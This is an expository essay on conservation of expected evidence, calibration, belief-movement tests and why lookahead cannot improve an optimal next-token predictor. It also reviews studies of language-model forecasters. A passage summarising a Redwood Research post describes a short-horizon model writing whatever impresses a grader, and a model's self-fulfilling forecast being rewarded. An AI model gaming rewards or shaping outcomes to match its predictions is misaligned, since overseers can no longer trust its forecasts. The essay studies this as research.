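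By contrast, reflection does seem to apply in a case by Luc Bovens (1995). A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Bovens thought she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs answered that reflection applies to her, and she should lower her confidence now, if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it correctly. Briggs seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists is already evidence about her own discovery. If she took it into account, she would have no reason to expect her confidence to fall further on average.

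### Changes of belief that count as learning

Skyrms instead used the principle to test whether a person regards a coming change of belief as learning. The test applies even when she can't say what her evidence will be. Suppose the car buyer listens to the engine and comes away more confident or less, but can't put into words what she heard, so there is no statement E on which she could update. Before listening, she can still ask whether she would be 95% confident on the supposition that listening will leave her 95% confident. If she passes this test for every level of confidence, her expected update is zero, and Skyrms showed that Good's theorem on the value of free evidence still holds.

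Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them. The buyer's changes of belief can therefore have the structure of conditioning even if she has no list of sounds and their meanings.

*In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) uses accuracy to argue that reflection holds for learning, which avoids the circularity of defining learning as a change that satisfies reflection. The inaccuracy of a belief in A is measured by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Persi's friend will be completely wrong 5% of the time, so her expected inaccuracy is 0.05. If she planned instead to stop at 0.95 after a report of heads and at 0.05 after a report of tails, it would be 0.0475. She could make this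 correction using only the belief she expects to have. Anyone who foresees a violation of reflection can, in the same way, describe a set of later beliefs that she expects to be more accurate. Huttegger extends the result from squared distance to a wider class of measures.

On this view, van Fraassen's bets correctly show that the woman who may take LSQ expects to form beliefs badly, but they give her no reason to change what she believes today. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would derange him. Ulysses was right not to adopt in advance the opinions he would have while listening.

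Huttegger counts forgetting as a defect too, though he allows that a person may reasonably accept it when avoiding it would be too burdensome. He and Briggs then disagree little about what anyone should believe. Both would let the woman keep her doubts about flying and let the diner believe what she sees.

### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Reflection can fail even when nobody forgets anything or takes a drug. The proof that the expected posterior equals the prior adds up the probabilities of the possible outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, this requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists, most prominently the statistician Bruno de Finetti, accepted the rule only for finite lists. In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish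 and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that under this weaker rule a reasoner can be sure in advance that the evidence will raise her probability for a hypothesis.

Suppose someone produces a whole number in one of two equally likely ways and announces it. Under hypothesis A, he tossed a coin until it landed heads and counted the tosses, so the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If A is false, he drew the number from a lottery that gives every whole number the same probability. That probability must be zero, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

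If he announces 3, the listener should become certain of A, since 3 has a probability of 1/8 under A and zero otherwise. The same holds for any other number. She is 50% confident in A today but knows she will be certain of it tomorrow. The theorem's average fails because its weights, the probabilities of the individual numbers, add up to only 1/2.

Countable additivity excludes such a lottery. Even if one allows the lottery, the problem disappears when there are only finitely many possible reports. Suppose the announcer gives the exact number only up to a million and otherwise says "more than a million". The listener then gives "more than a million" a probability of almost exactly 1/2, and hearing it would make her almost certain that A is false. Since people can tell only finitely many reports apart, this failure matters more for the foundations of probability than for anyone's actual beliefs.

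### Evidence that overlaps

The theorem also requires the possible pieces of evidence to be mutually exclusive, which is harder to guarantee. Suppose a woman is 50% confident that her colleagues like her, and asks a friend. If they do, the friend will say so plainly, and her confidence will rise to 100%. If they don't, the friend will answer so vaguely that her evidence leaves both possibilities open, and she will stay at 50%. Her expected posterior is therefore 75%.

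If she could recognize the mumble as the absence of a compliment, her confidence that they like her would fall to zero in the bad case, and the average would be 50% again. But in the bad case she can't tell from her evidence what her evidence is. Her two possible pieces of evidence are "they like me" and "they like me or they don't", which overlap.

Bernhard Salow (2018) thought it impossible to set up an inquiry that one expects to favour the answer one wants. He argued from this that a person's evidence must always include the facts about what is and is not part of her evidence. Others accept that evidence can overlap. On their view, updating by conditional probability can conflict with obeying reflection. J. Dmitri Gallow (2021) replaced updating by conditional probability with a rule designed to maximize expected accuracy, while some others hold that a person who violates reflection in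 such a case may still be rational.

Salow's argument is persuasive for inquiries that a person sets up on purpose, because she knows how she arranged them. It is less persuasive for ordinary perception, because someone who glimpses a distant clock may be unable to say exactly how much she has learned from it.

Briggs's correction also fits the woman who asks her friend. She already knows that if she ends up at 50%, her colleagues don't like her, so D is 0.5 in that case and zero in the other. The average is 0.25, which is exactly the rise she foresees. Leaving aside infinite lotteries, the change a person expects in her own probability is zero whenever the errors she expects of her later self cancel on average. They may cancel by luck, as they do for Persi's friend. To be sure that they cancel for every question, she must be certain that she will keep the evidence she has, add only truths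 to it, recognize what she has learned, and adopt the probability that her present beliefs assign given all her evidence.

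## Calibrated forecasts and foreseeable updates

A person who expects no change in her own belief can still be badly wrong about the world. An outsider checking her has a record of her forecasts and of what happened, but can't see how she expects her beliefs to change. Forecasts can be good in three different ways.

### Coherent, calibrated and optimal forecasts

Forecasts are coherent if they all derive from one joint distribution. They are calibrated if they match frequencies; for example, 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. They are optimal if each is the true probability given all the information the forecaster has.

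Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, but a forecaster gives rain a probability of 90% every morning. She gives a dry day 10% and two wet days in a row 81%. Her forecasts are coherent because they never contradict each other, but they are not calibrated because it rains much less often than she predicts.

A second forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. It rains on 30% of those mornings, so she is calibrated. But she ignores her barometer, which falls on 40% of days. When it falls, the chance of rain is 60%, and otherwise it is 10%. A third forecaster reads the barometer and gives these two numbers. She is also calibrated, but her average log loss is 0.46, compared with 0.61 for the second forecaster.

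The third forecaster is optimal if the barometer is her only evidence. An optimal forecaster is calibrated in the long run, because the days she gives a 60% chance of rain have a 60% chance of rain. But someone who never looks at the sky can also be calibrated if she knows the base rate.

### A calibrated forecaster who forgets

Calibrated forecasts can still change in ways that someone can foresee. Suppose a referee has tossed a fair coin out of a forecaster's sight. Two witnesses, A and B, each name the right side 80% of the time, with independent errors. The forecaster hears A today and B tomorrow, by which time she has forgotten A's report. Each day she gives heads a probability of 80% if that day's witness names heads and 20% if he names tails. She is calibrated on both days, because a witness who names heads is right 80% of the time.

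Suppose A has named heads. B will agree with him if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Her expected forecast tomorrow is therefore 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608. Anyone who hears her say 80% today can foresee an average fall of about 19 points. If A names tails, her forecast starts at 20% and rises by the same amount on average. Over many tosses the falls and rises cancel, so an outsider who checks only her average change will find nothing wrong.

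He can find the fault by sorting the tosses by both forecasts:

| Today's forecast | Tomorrow's forecast | Share of tosses | Actual frequency of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 34% | 94.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 34% | 5.9% |

A forecaster who remembered A's report would give the numbers in the last column. After A named heads, she would move to 94.1% if B agreed and to 50% if he didn't. Her expected forecast would still be 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. Her average log loss tomorrow would be 0.37 instead of 0.50.

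In general, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's, and suppose that among cases with the same p and q, the event happens with frequency q. Then among cases with the same p, the average of q equals the frequency of the event. If today's forecast is calibrated, that frequency is p, so the average of q is also p, and nobody can use today's forecast to predict whether tomorrow's will be higher or lower on average. The forgetful forecaster is calibrated on each day separately but doesn't meet the first condition, which requires tomorrow's forecast to be calibrated even among cases with the same forecast today.

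Later forecasts meet this condition if they keep the information behind the earlier ones and use it correctly. Coherence alone is not enough, because the forecaster can fail the condition even though each of her forecasts is the correct conditional probability, under the same joint distribution, given the one report she remembers. Like the diner who will forget her spaghetti, she loses earlier information, but in her case an outsider can detect the problem from the record.

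### Where "priced in" comes from

A trader could profit from the forgetful forecaster if she is always willing to buy or sell, at the price that matches her forecast, a contract that pays $100 for heads. After A names heads, he sells her the contract for $80 and buys it back the next day for $60.80 on average. In a market with many such traders, competition should remove this profit by moving today's price to reflect foreseeable news.

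The economist Paul Samuelson gave this idea a mathematical form in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015). A wheat futures contract is an agreement to deliver wheat on a later date, such as next May, at a price fixed now. Samuelson assumed that this price is the expected price of wheat in May, given what is known today. Tomorrow's futures price will be the expected May price given what is known tomorrow. By the law of iterated expectations, the expected value of tomorrow's futures price is today's futures price. The contract therefore has an expected gain of zero, and its past price changes are uncorrelated with the next one.

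The price of wheat itself may still follow a well-known pattern. If wheat is $5 a bushel after the October harvest and people expect it to be $6 by May, when stocks are low, the May contract already costs $6 in October. As with the car buyer's confidence in "my verdict", the theorem applies only to an estimate of one fixed quantity.

Samuelson's theorem makes the strong assumptions that traders know the true probabilities, keep what they have learned, and care only about the expected gain. He relaxed the last assumption slightly by allowing the price to grow at a constant average percentage rate, as it might if people wanted a return for holding the contract. The theorem is not evidence that prices in any actual market satisfy these assumptions.

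If prices in a real market drift predictably, the traders may be forecasting badly, or the price may not be their forecast. Suppose everyone correctly believes that the chance of a recession is 25%. People might still pay $30 for a contract that pays $100 in a recession, because they would need the money most then. The price will then fall by $5 on average by the time the contract settles, even though nobody has misjudged the chance.

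A record of someone's stated beliefs avoids this problem but has another, because each outcome appears in it as often as it happened, not as often as the person expected. If only half of the cars that the car buyer thinks are 90% likely to be sound really are, her brother's calculation is correct, and her probability will fall to 0.696 on average. Someone who saw only the record might conclude that she overreacts to bad news, when her only mistake was her prior.

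### Movement and the reduction of uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived a test that an outsider can apply without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. Their paper, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021.

Let p again be a person's probability today and q her probability tomorrow. Augenblick and Rabin measure the movement of her belief by (q − p)² and her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. Multiplying out shows that

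(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

When a forecast changes from p to q, its movement is (q − p)² and its uncertainty falls by p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (1 − 2p)(q − p), which is zero on average if the expected value of q is p. Expected movement then equals expected reduction in uncertainty, both for one step and for a sum over many steps. Someone who will eventually learn the truth will have no uncertainty left, so she should expect a total movement of p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast.

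The car buyer's expected movement is 0.87 × 0.083² + 0.13 × 0.554² = 0.046. Her uncertainty starts at 0.09, then falls to 0.017 after a pass or rises to 0.226 after a failure. The average is 0.044, so the expected reduction is also 0.046. The forgetful forecaster fails the test because her expected reduction is zero but her expected movement is not. Her uncertainty is 0.16 on both days whatever she hears, but 32% of the time her forecast moves by 0.6, which gives an expected movement of 0.32 × 0.6² = 0.115.

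The term (2p − 1)(p − q) determines which errors the test can detect. Movement is excessive if forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% and too small if they drift away from it. When p is 50%, the term is zero for any q, so a person who always went from 50% to 75% would pass.

Augenblick and Rabin chose the measure because several common errors produce such drifts. They simulated people who start at 50% and receive a series of signals, each 75% reliable, before learning the truth after 20 periods. For people who give too little weight to what they already believed, raising their prior odds to the power 0.75 at each step, the ratio of movement to reduction in uncertainty is 2.44. The ratio is 1.27 for people who exaggerate each new signal (power 1.25), 0.73 for people who underreact to signals (power 0.75), and 0.90 for people who cling to their earlier beliefs (power 1.25).

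A single record can show that a forecast moved too much, but not that it moved too little. Someone who starts at 50% should expect the squared changes in their forecast to total 0.25, and since squared changes are never negative, the total can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. If the volcano stays quiet for all ten weeks, the total is only 0.046, although the expected total at the start was 0.227. The forecaster made no mistake. The expected total was higher because it included the jump to 100% that an eruption, which was more likely than not, would have caused.

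Augenblick and Rabin used 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organizers encouraged the volunteers to update and paid them for taking part, but not for accuracy. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, a gap too large to be chance. Random errors in reporting a belief also add movement, but to explain the excess they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a forecast of 50%. Volunteers with excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who gave more forecasts than average. The total movement doesn't show whether people overreacted to news or neglected what they already knew.

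The baseball website FanGraphs uses an algorithm to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams in similar situations won over roughly the previous ten years. Over 11,753 games the ratio was 0.931, so these forecasts moved slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that baseball may have changed since those earlier games, or that the algorithm uses a fact at one moment and drops it the next, because it uses the current score but not how the score came about. They point out that the algorithm is still well calibrated, as the forgetful forecaster was.

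The last data set came from Betfair, a British betting exchange, and covered 286,257 sporting events. The ratio was 1.046, and it fell to 1.012 after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. It was 1.16 for American football and 0.99 for basketball. Augenblick and Rabin describe this as a joint test of whether prices can represent beliefs and whether those beliefs follow Bayesian updating. The first assumption is more plausible here than for the recession contract, since few people value an extra dollar more if Denver wins than if it loses.

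The near balance on Betfair reflects two opposite errors, overreaction early in the games and underreaction late, so a ratio near 1 is weaker support for the forecasts than it looks. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. That pattern would fit the Betfair games if early plays usually reveal less about the result than late ones.

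### Language models that forecast

Language models can state probabilities for future events, but these may be incoherent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the conservation formula as a check in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked a model, in separate queries, for the probabilities of P, of Q, of P if Q happens, and of P if Q doesn't happen. Suppose the model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and a tax cut a 70% chance if the party wins and a 20% chance if it loses. The tax cut should then have a probability of 45%, so an answer of 60% is incoherent. This check doesn't depend on how often the events happen, so a bad prior can't cause a failure.

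Conservation was one of ten such checks. Others compared forecasts for an event and its negation, or for two events and their conjunction. To put violations on a common scale, Paleka and colleagues calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They tested 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on events that occurred after the period covered by the models' training data. Forecasters with fewer violations also tended to have lower Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but other checks had little relation to accuracy.

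Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program asked the forecaster related questions and adjusted the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The answers became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not on other checks, and the forecasts became no more accurate. This can happen because a forecaster may have no contradictions to repair, like the rain forecaster who gives 90% every morning. Consistency and accuracy probably go together across models because the more capable ones do better at both.

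Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the predictions that models make during in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to the model's weights. In one experiment, they gave models 50 tosses of a simulated coin and had them continue the sequence. The tosses that a model generates carry no new information about the coin, so its predictions should stay the same on average as it adds more of them. Falck and colleagues compared the results with those of a Bayesian reasoner.

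The models ranged from Llama 2 with seven billion parameters to GPT-4. Most passed with 25 generated tosses, though GPT-4 failed in two of the three settings, and failures were more common with 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in ordinary language. Longer sequences are harder, possibly because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

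Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is right for a reasoner who knows that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, but it doesn't mean that the models violated conservation of expected evidence. A model that samples each item from its own forecast defines a joint distribution over whole sequences, and conservation holds within any joint distribution. A reasoner who suspected that the coin was wearing down could coherently expect later tosses to differ from earlier ones, although that suspicion would have been wrong for the coin in the experiment.

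He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested how a model's stated opinion changes as it reasons in writing. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line to the change in belief as a function of the starting belief. The Martingale Score is the slope of this line, which should be zero if the starting belief doesn't predict the change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment. The forgetful forecaster has the opposite tendency. Her forecast falls by 0.192 from 0.8 and rises by 0.192 from 0.2, so her slope is −0.64.

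He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on questions from forecasting sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about which papers a machine learning conference should accept. They tried three prompts with each model on each kind of task. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. A score of 0.037 means that the gap between a belief of 0.9 and one of 0.1 widens by about 0.03 with each step of reasoning, and a chain of reasoning has many steps. A prompt that asked for critical thinking made almost no difference on average. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significantly different from zero.

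These models received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so an ideal reasoner wouldn't have changed its belief. A limited reasoner may well change its mind by thinking, but a foreseeable change shows that its first or last belief could have been better. The slope alone doesn't show which. If a model's first answers are too cautious, good reasoning will move them away from the middle, and the score will be positive.

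The forecasts' accuracy suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation. On the forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% at a score of zero, and worse than that at a score of 0.04. He and colleagues take this as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. However, this is a correlation across combinations, and even with their controls for model, prompt and method, something else could cause both the entrenchment and the inaccuracy. They also acknowledge that they did not establish the link for the conference papers.

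GPT-4o may also have rated some beliefs incorrectly. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who rated a small sample. Random errors would lower the slope, because overestimating the starting belief makes the next change look like a fall, so they can't explain the positive scores. But GPT-4o could have produced some of those scores by rating beliefs as firmer just because the arguments were longer.

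### Training a forecast on a later forecast

If a good forecaster's present belief equals her expected later belief, a trainer could reward today's forecast for matching a later one, without waiting for the outcome. In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), a post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Arun proposes this for models that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. A trainer can check a one-month forecast against the facts while such a model still cares about the result. But when asked about an event three months away, the model may write whatever will impress a grader today, even if it could have forecast the event well.

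Arun's example is an election on November 7. On August 7, the model predicts the forecast it will make on September 7. On September 7, it predicts its October 7 forecast, and on October 7, it predicts the election result. The trainer rewards each of the first two forecasts according to how well it matches the next one, and the last according to how well it matches the result. Each reward therefore comes within about a month of the forecast.

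The law of iterated expectations justifies the chain. If the October forecast is the expected result given what the model knows in October, and the September forecast is the expected October forecast, then the September forecast is also the expected result. This requires the model to retain its September information until October. If a trainer used the forgetful forecaster's second forecast as the target for her first, her best first forecast after A named heads would be 0.608, although the probability that the coin landed heads is 0.8.

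Temporal difference learning, an older method for training programs by reward, works in much the same way. The program estimates how much reward will follow from its present situation, takes a step, and moves the old estimate towards the new one. Arun's aim is different because the model may already be able to forecast well and only lack a reason to. In that case, the chain might work before any training if the model believes the promised rewards will follow.

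A bias that enters at every step would grow along the chain. Suppose the model always answers three points above the forecast it expects to make next. Its October forecast is then three points too high, September's six and August's nine. A direct forecast in August with the same bias would have been only three points too high. The reward rule affects how fast the error grows. With the Brier score, a constant optimistic bias adds the same amount at each step. With log loss, it multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor, so Arun describes the growth as exponential. An error that affects only the final forecast of the election, such as one caused by missing information about the voters, enters the chain once.

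The growing bias would be visible in the record, because the forecasts would fall by an average of three points a month. Arun expects training to correct it, since each forecast would miss the next one in the same direction and lose reward. But the correction has to begin with the October forecast, the only one the trainer compares with the facts. Without that comparison, the forecasts could all agree on any number and earn full reward. Arun reports no experiment on how quickly the correction reaches the earlier forecasts.

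The method also needs an outcome that the forecasts don't influence. The fixed text used in a language model's first training stage meets this condition, but events that are forecast publicly may not. Arun imagines several AI companies asking such a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model forecasts that they will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind. The forecast comes true, and the model is rewarded for it.

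## Why lookahead cannot improve an optimal next-step predictor

A public forecast can change the event it is about, but nothing a model predicts can change the next word of a finished document. Krueger and nostalgebraist relied on this when they argued that an optimal predictor gains nothing from lookahead. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The predictor returns P(x | h), the true probability of each next item x given the history h.
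2. The imagined continuations come from h and random numbers alone, and the random numbers have nothing to do with how the real text goes on.
3. The only goal is the lowest expected log loss on the next item.
4. The forecast has no effect on which item comes next.

It follows that no rule for forecasting from the imagined continuations, including averaging over them or beam search, does better than P(x | h).

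### Averaging over the continuations

Let f stand for one possible future, meaning the rest of the text after h. Exactly one future will turn out to be the real one, so the proof for the mechanic's grades applies again, with futures in place of grades:

P(x | h) = sum over f of P(f | h) × P(x | h, f).

If a predictor draws futures from P(f | h), works out what each implies for the next item, and averages the results, it gets back the forecast it started with.

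Suppose a text breaks off after "For lunch she ate", and the next two words will be an article and a fruit. The fruit is an apple with probability 0.3, an orange with 0.1, a pear with 0.4 and a banana with 0.2. The optimal forecast for "an" is therefore 0.4.

A next-step predictor predicts the article before the fruit. It assigns "an" a probability of 0.4, and after "an" it assigns 0.75 to "apple" and 0.25 to "orange". It assigns "a" a probability of 0.6, and after "a" it assigns two thirds to "pear" and one third to "banana". Multiplying along each path gives the four probabilities above. Adding the two paths that begin with "an" gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, the same probability the predictor first assigned to "an".

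The same thing happens if the predictor is wrong. If it gave "an" a probability of 0.7, about 70% of its rollouts would begin with "an", so counting them would not reveal the mistake. This result doesn't apply to Maxwell's amplified predictor because beam search discards most continuations, and the first words of those that remain can occur in different proportions from the forecast.

Conservation of expected evidence also can't show by itself that lookahead fails to improve an optimal next-step predictor, so Krueger's objection needs a further step. The car buyer's expected posterior is 0.9, the same as her prior, but the inspection reduces her expected log loss by 0.165. The theorem applies to both her inspection and an imagined future, so it can't explain why only the inspection is useful.

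### No information beyond the history

The missing step is that a rollout carries no information about the real next item that h doesn't already contain. The predictor produced the rollout from h and some random numbers, and the author of the text had no access to either the numbers or the rollout. So, given h, the rollout and the real next item are independent:

P(x | h, rollout) = P(x | h).

Whatever fruit the rollouts contain, the real text still continues with "an" 40% of the time.

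Now let q be the forecast that someone makes after looking ahead. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, gives a standard decomposition of its expected log loss:

expected log loss of q = entropy of P + KL(P||q).

KL(P||q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over x of P(x | h) × log(P(x | h) / q(x)). The decomposition follows from writing −log q as −log P + log(P/q) and averaging each term. The entropy is the loss that even an optimal predictor has, and the divergence is the extra loss from forecasting q instead of P.

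This extra loss is never negative. The natural logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. If we set t = q/P and average under P, the average of log(q/P) is at most the sum of q minus the sum of P, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is minus that average, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only if q equals P for every item. This holds for the q produced by any set of rollouts, so it also holds on average over the rollouts.

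In the lunch example, the optimal forecast has an expected log loss of 0.673 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Lowering the predicted probability of "an" from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the expected loss by 0.023 nats, to 0.696.

Maxwell's method also makes the forecast slightly worse here. A beam of width two ends with "a pear" and "an apple", so half of the surviving continuations begin with "an". Averaging this share with the original forecast of 0.4 gives 0.45, which raises the expected log loss by 0.005 nats. Ordinary rollouts are unbiased, but they add noise. Averaging the forecast with the share of "an" among ten rollouts raises the expected log loss by 0.013 nats. With more rollouts, the share would settle at 0.4 and the increase would approach zero, but the expected loss could never fall below that of the original forecast.

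An optimal predictor would gain nothing from rollouts even if they stayed realistic at every distance, so the proof doesn't depend on nostalgebraist's point that rollouts soon diverge from the real text. Predictability also doesn't always fade steadily with distance. In one of Catt's examples, a series with a strong yearly pattern, knowing this month's value reduces the expected log loss by 0.14 nats for next month, by almost nothing for six months ahead, and by 0.49 nats for twelve months ahead.

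### Other ways of scoring the forecast

The argument works for many penalties besides log loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theory. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty only by stating the probabilities she believes. One theorem in the paper covers forecasts that may depend on available information, as a forecast of the next item depends on h. It implies that under any strictly proper rule, the true conditional distribution has a lower expected penalty than every other forecast. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, established this for log loss in 1952.

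*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) considers forecasts that someone could mimic with a given forecast as their only information. None of these can have a better average score than the correct conditional probability given that forecast. If the given forecast is the predictor's P(x | h), a forecast made from rollouts is of this kind, because h and random numbers together provide no more information about the next item than P(x | h) does.

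A corresponding result holds for decisions. Suppose a reader wins $1 if she guesses the article correctly. She should guess "a" every time, which wins 60% of the time. If she guesses whichever article appears in a single rollout, she wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a decision maker who faces a sequence of such choices, with payoffs that depend only on her action and the next item. If she knows the true conditional distribution at every step and chooses the best action for it, her expected total payoff is at least as high as that of any fixed action.

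*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes predicting from the true distribution, when it is known, as "obviously the best prediction scheme". This is obvious once the premises are stated, but people can easily forget them when discussing a real language model.

### Observed and imagined futures

Reading ahead in the real text does help. Suppose the sentence after the lunch sentence contains the word "crunchy" half the time if the fruit is an apple, one time in ten if it is a pear, and never if it is an orange or a banana. One reader reads the real sentence before she forecasts the article. Another has the predictor generate a sentence, then updates on it as if it were real.

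| Next sentence | Probability | Forecast for "an" | Frequency of "an" if the sentence is real | Frequency of "an" if it is imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "crunchy" | 0.19 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.4 |
| Doesn't | 0.81 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.4 |

Both readers make the same forecasts with the same probabilities, averaging 0.4. Reading the real sentence lowers expected log loss from 0.673 to 0.598, but reading the imagined one raises it to 0.756, because the forecast changes and the frequency of "an" doesn't change with it. The reader of the imagined sentence should stay at 0.4, since a sentence her own predictor made up is not evidence about the fruit.

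*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that under a strictly proper score, additional information improves the expected score of a forecaster who uses it correctly, unless the outcome is independent of that information given what she already has. With log loss, the improvement equals the mutual information between the additional information and the outcome, given h. This is 0.075 nats for the real sentence, which depends on the fruit, and zero for the imagined one, which doesn't.

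Some language models see the text on both sides of the word they predict. Google trained BERT, for example, to fill in blanks in the middle of a passage. For such a model, "crunchy" is ordinary evidence, but a next-step predictor has only the text before the blank.

Falck and colleagues give a practical example of the mistake. A drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The generated results contain no data about the drug. If including them changes the average forecast for a real patient, the model is "creating new knowledge" where there is none, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

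Imagined futures can still show how firm a forecast is. Suppose a woman starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees four heads in five tosses. Her forecast for heads on the next toss is 5/7, or 0.714. She can simulate a toss from this forecast, update as if it had happened, and repeat until the forecast settles. Over many runs, the final values average 0.714 with a standard deviation of 0.16. If she had instead seen 357 heads in 500 tosses, her forecast would be almost the same, but the final values would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

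*Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) develops this procedure into a general method of statistical inference. The woman learns nothing about the coin from the simulated tosses, so her forecast for the next toss does not change. The simulation shows how much she expects real tosses to change her mind.

### Which probabilities stay the same on average

The probability that an optimal predictor gives a particular word can change predictably from one position to the next, even if its forecast already reflects the future. After "For lunch she ate", the probability that the next word is "apple" is zero, because an article has to come first. One word later, it is 0.75 if the article was "an" and zero if it was "a", so it rises to 0.3 on average, weighted by the probability of each article.

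Nothing is wrong with these forecasts, because they are about different events. The first is about the word directly after "ate" and the second is about the word after that. For a fair comparison, one has to choose a single event, such as the second word after "ate" being "apple", and follow its probability:

| Text so far | "apple" is the next word | "apple" is the second word after "ate" |
|---|---|---|
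| "For lunch she ate" | 0 | 0.3 |
| "For lunch she ate an" (probability 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "For lunch she ate a" (probability 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Average after the article | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The probability in the last column starts at 0.3 and averages 0.3 after the article. The successive probabilities of any fixed event form a Doob martingale, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob. The event can be far ahead in the text. The probability that the keeper in the story of the gate survives to the last page may change with every word, but its expected change under an optimal predictor is zero.

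According to Falck and colleagues, next-item forecasts form a martingale only when, given the same history, every later item has the same distribution as the next one. Tosses of one coin meet this condition, so the woman with the coin could treat her forecast for the next toss as a martingale. English sentences don't satisfy it, because an article rarely follows another article. Similarly, Samuelson's wheat prices need not form a martingale, although his futures prices do.

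### How an optimal forecast depends on later text

An optimal predictor can't improve its forecast by looking ahead, but its forecast still depends on what is likely to come later. Suppose an earlier page of the lunch story mentions that the woman is allergic to apples. If this rules out apples and leaves the other fruits in their old proportions, the probability of "an" falls from 0.4 to 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143. The allergy affects the probability of the article only by changing which nouns are likely to follow it.

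The dependence can extend to the end of the sequence. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) constructs an optimal predictor for tasks whose answers are strings of 0s and 1s. The predictor starts with the probability of every complete answer. To forecast what follows a given beginning, it sums the probabilities of all complete answers that start that way and continue with 0, then does the same for those that continue with 1 and those that end there. It divides each sum by the total of the three.

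For example, suppose the possible answers are 00 with probability 0.3, 01 with 0.5 and 011 with 0.2. After 01, only 01 and 011 remain possible, so the probability that the answer ends there is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714, and the probability that it continues with 1 is 0.286.

This predictor looks ahead through every possible continuation. Its forecasts are optimal, so a second round of lookahead would not improve them. A table that listed its forecast for each beginning would predict just as well without any search. The four premises constrain only a predictor's forecasts, so they don't imply that an optimal predictor works without lookahead. Byrnes could therefore be right that a good language model has to anticipate the structure of a sentence, even if Krueger is right that adding a search could not improve an optimal one.

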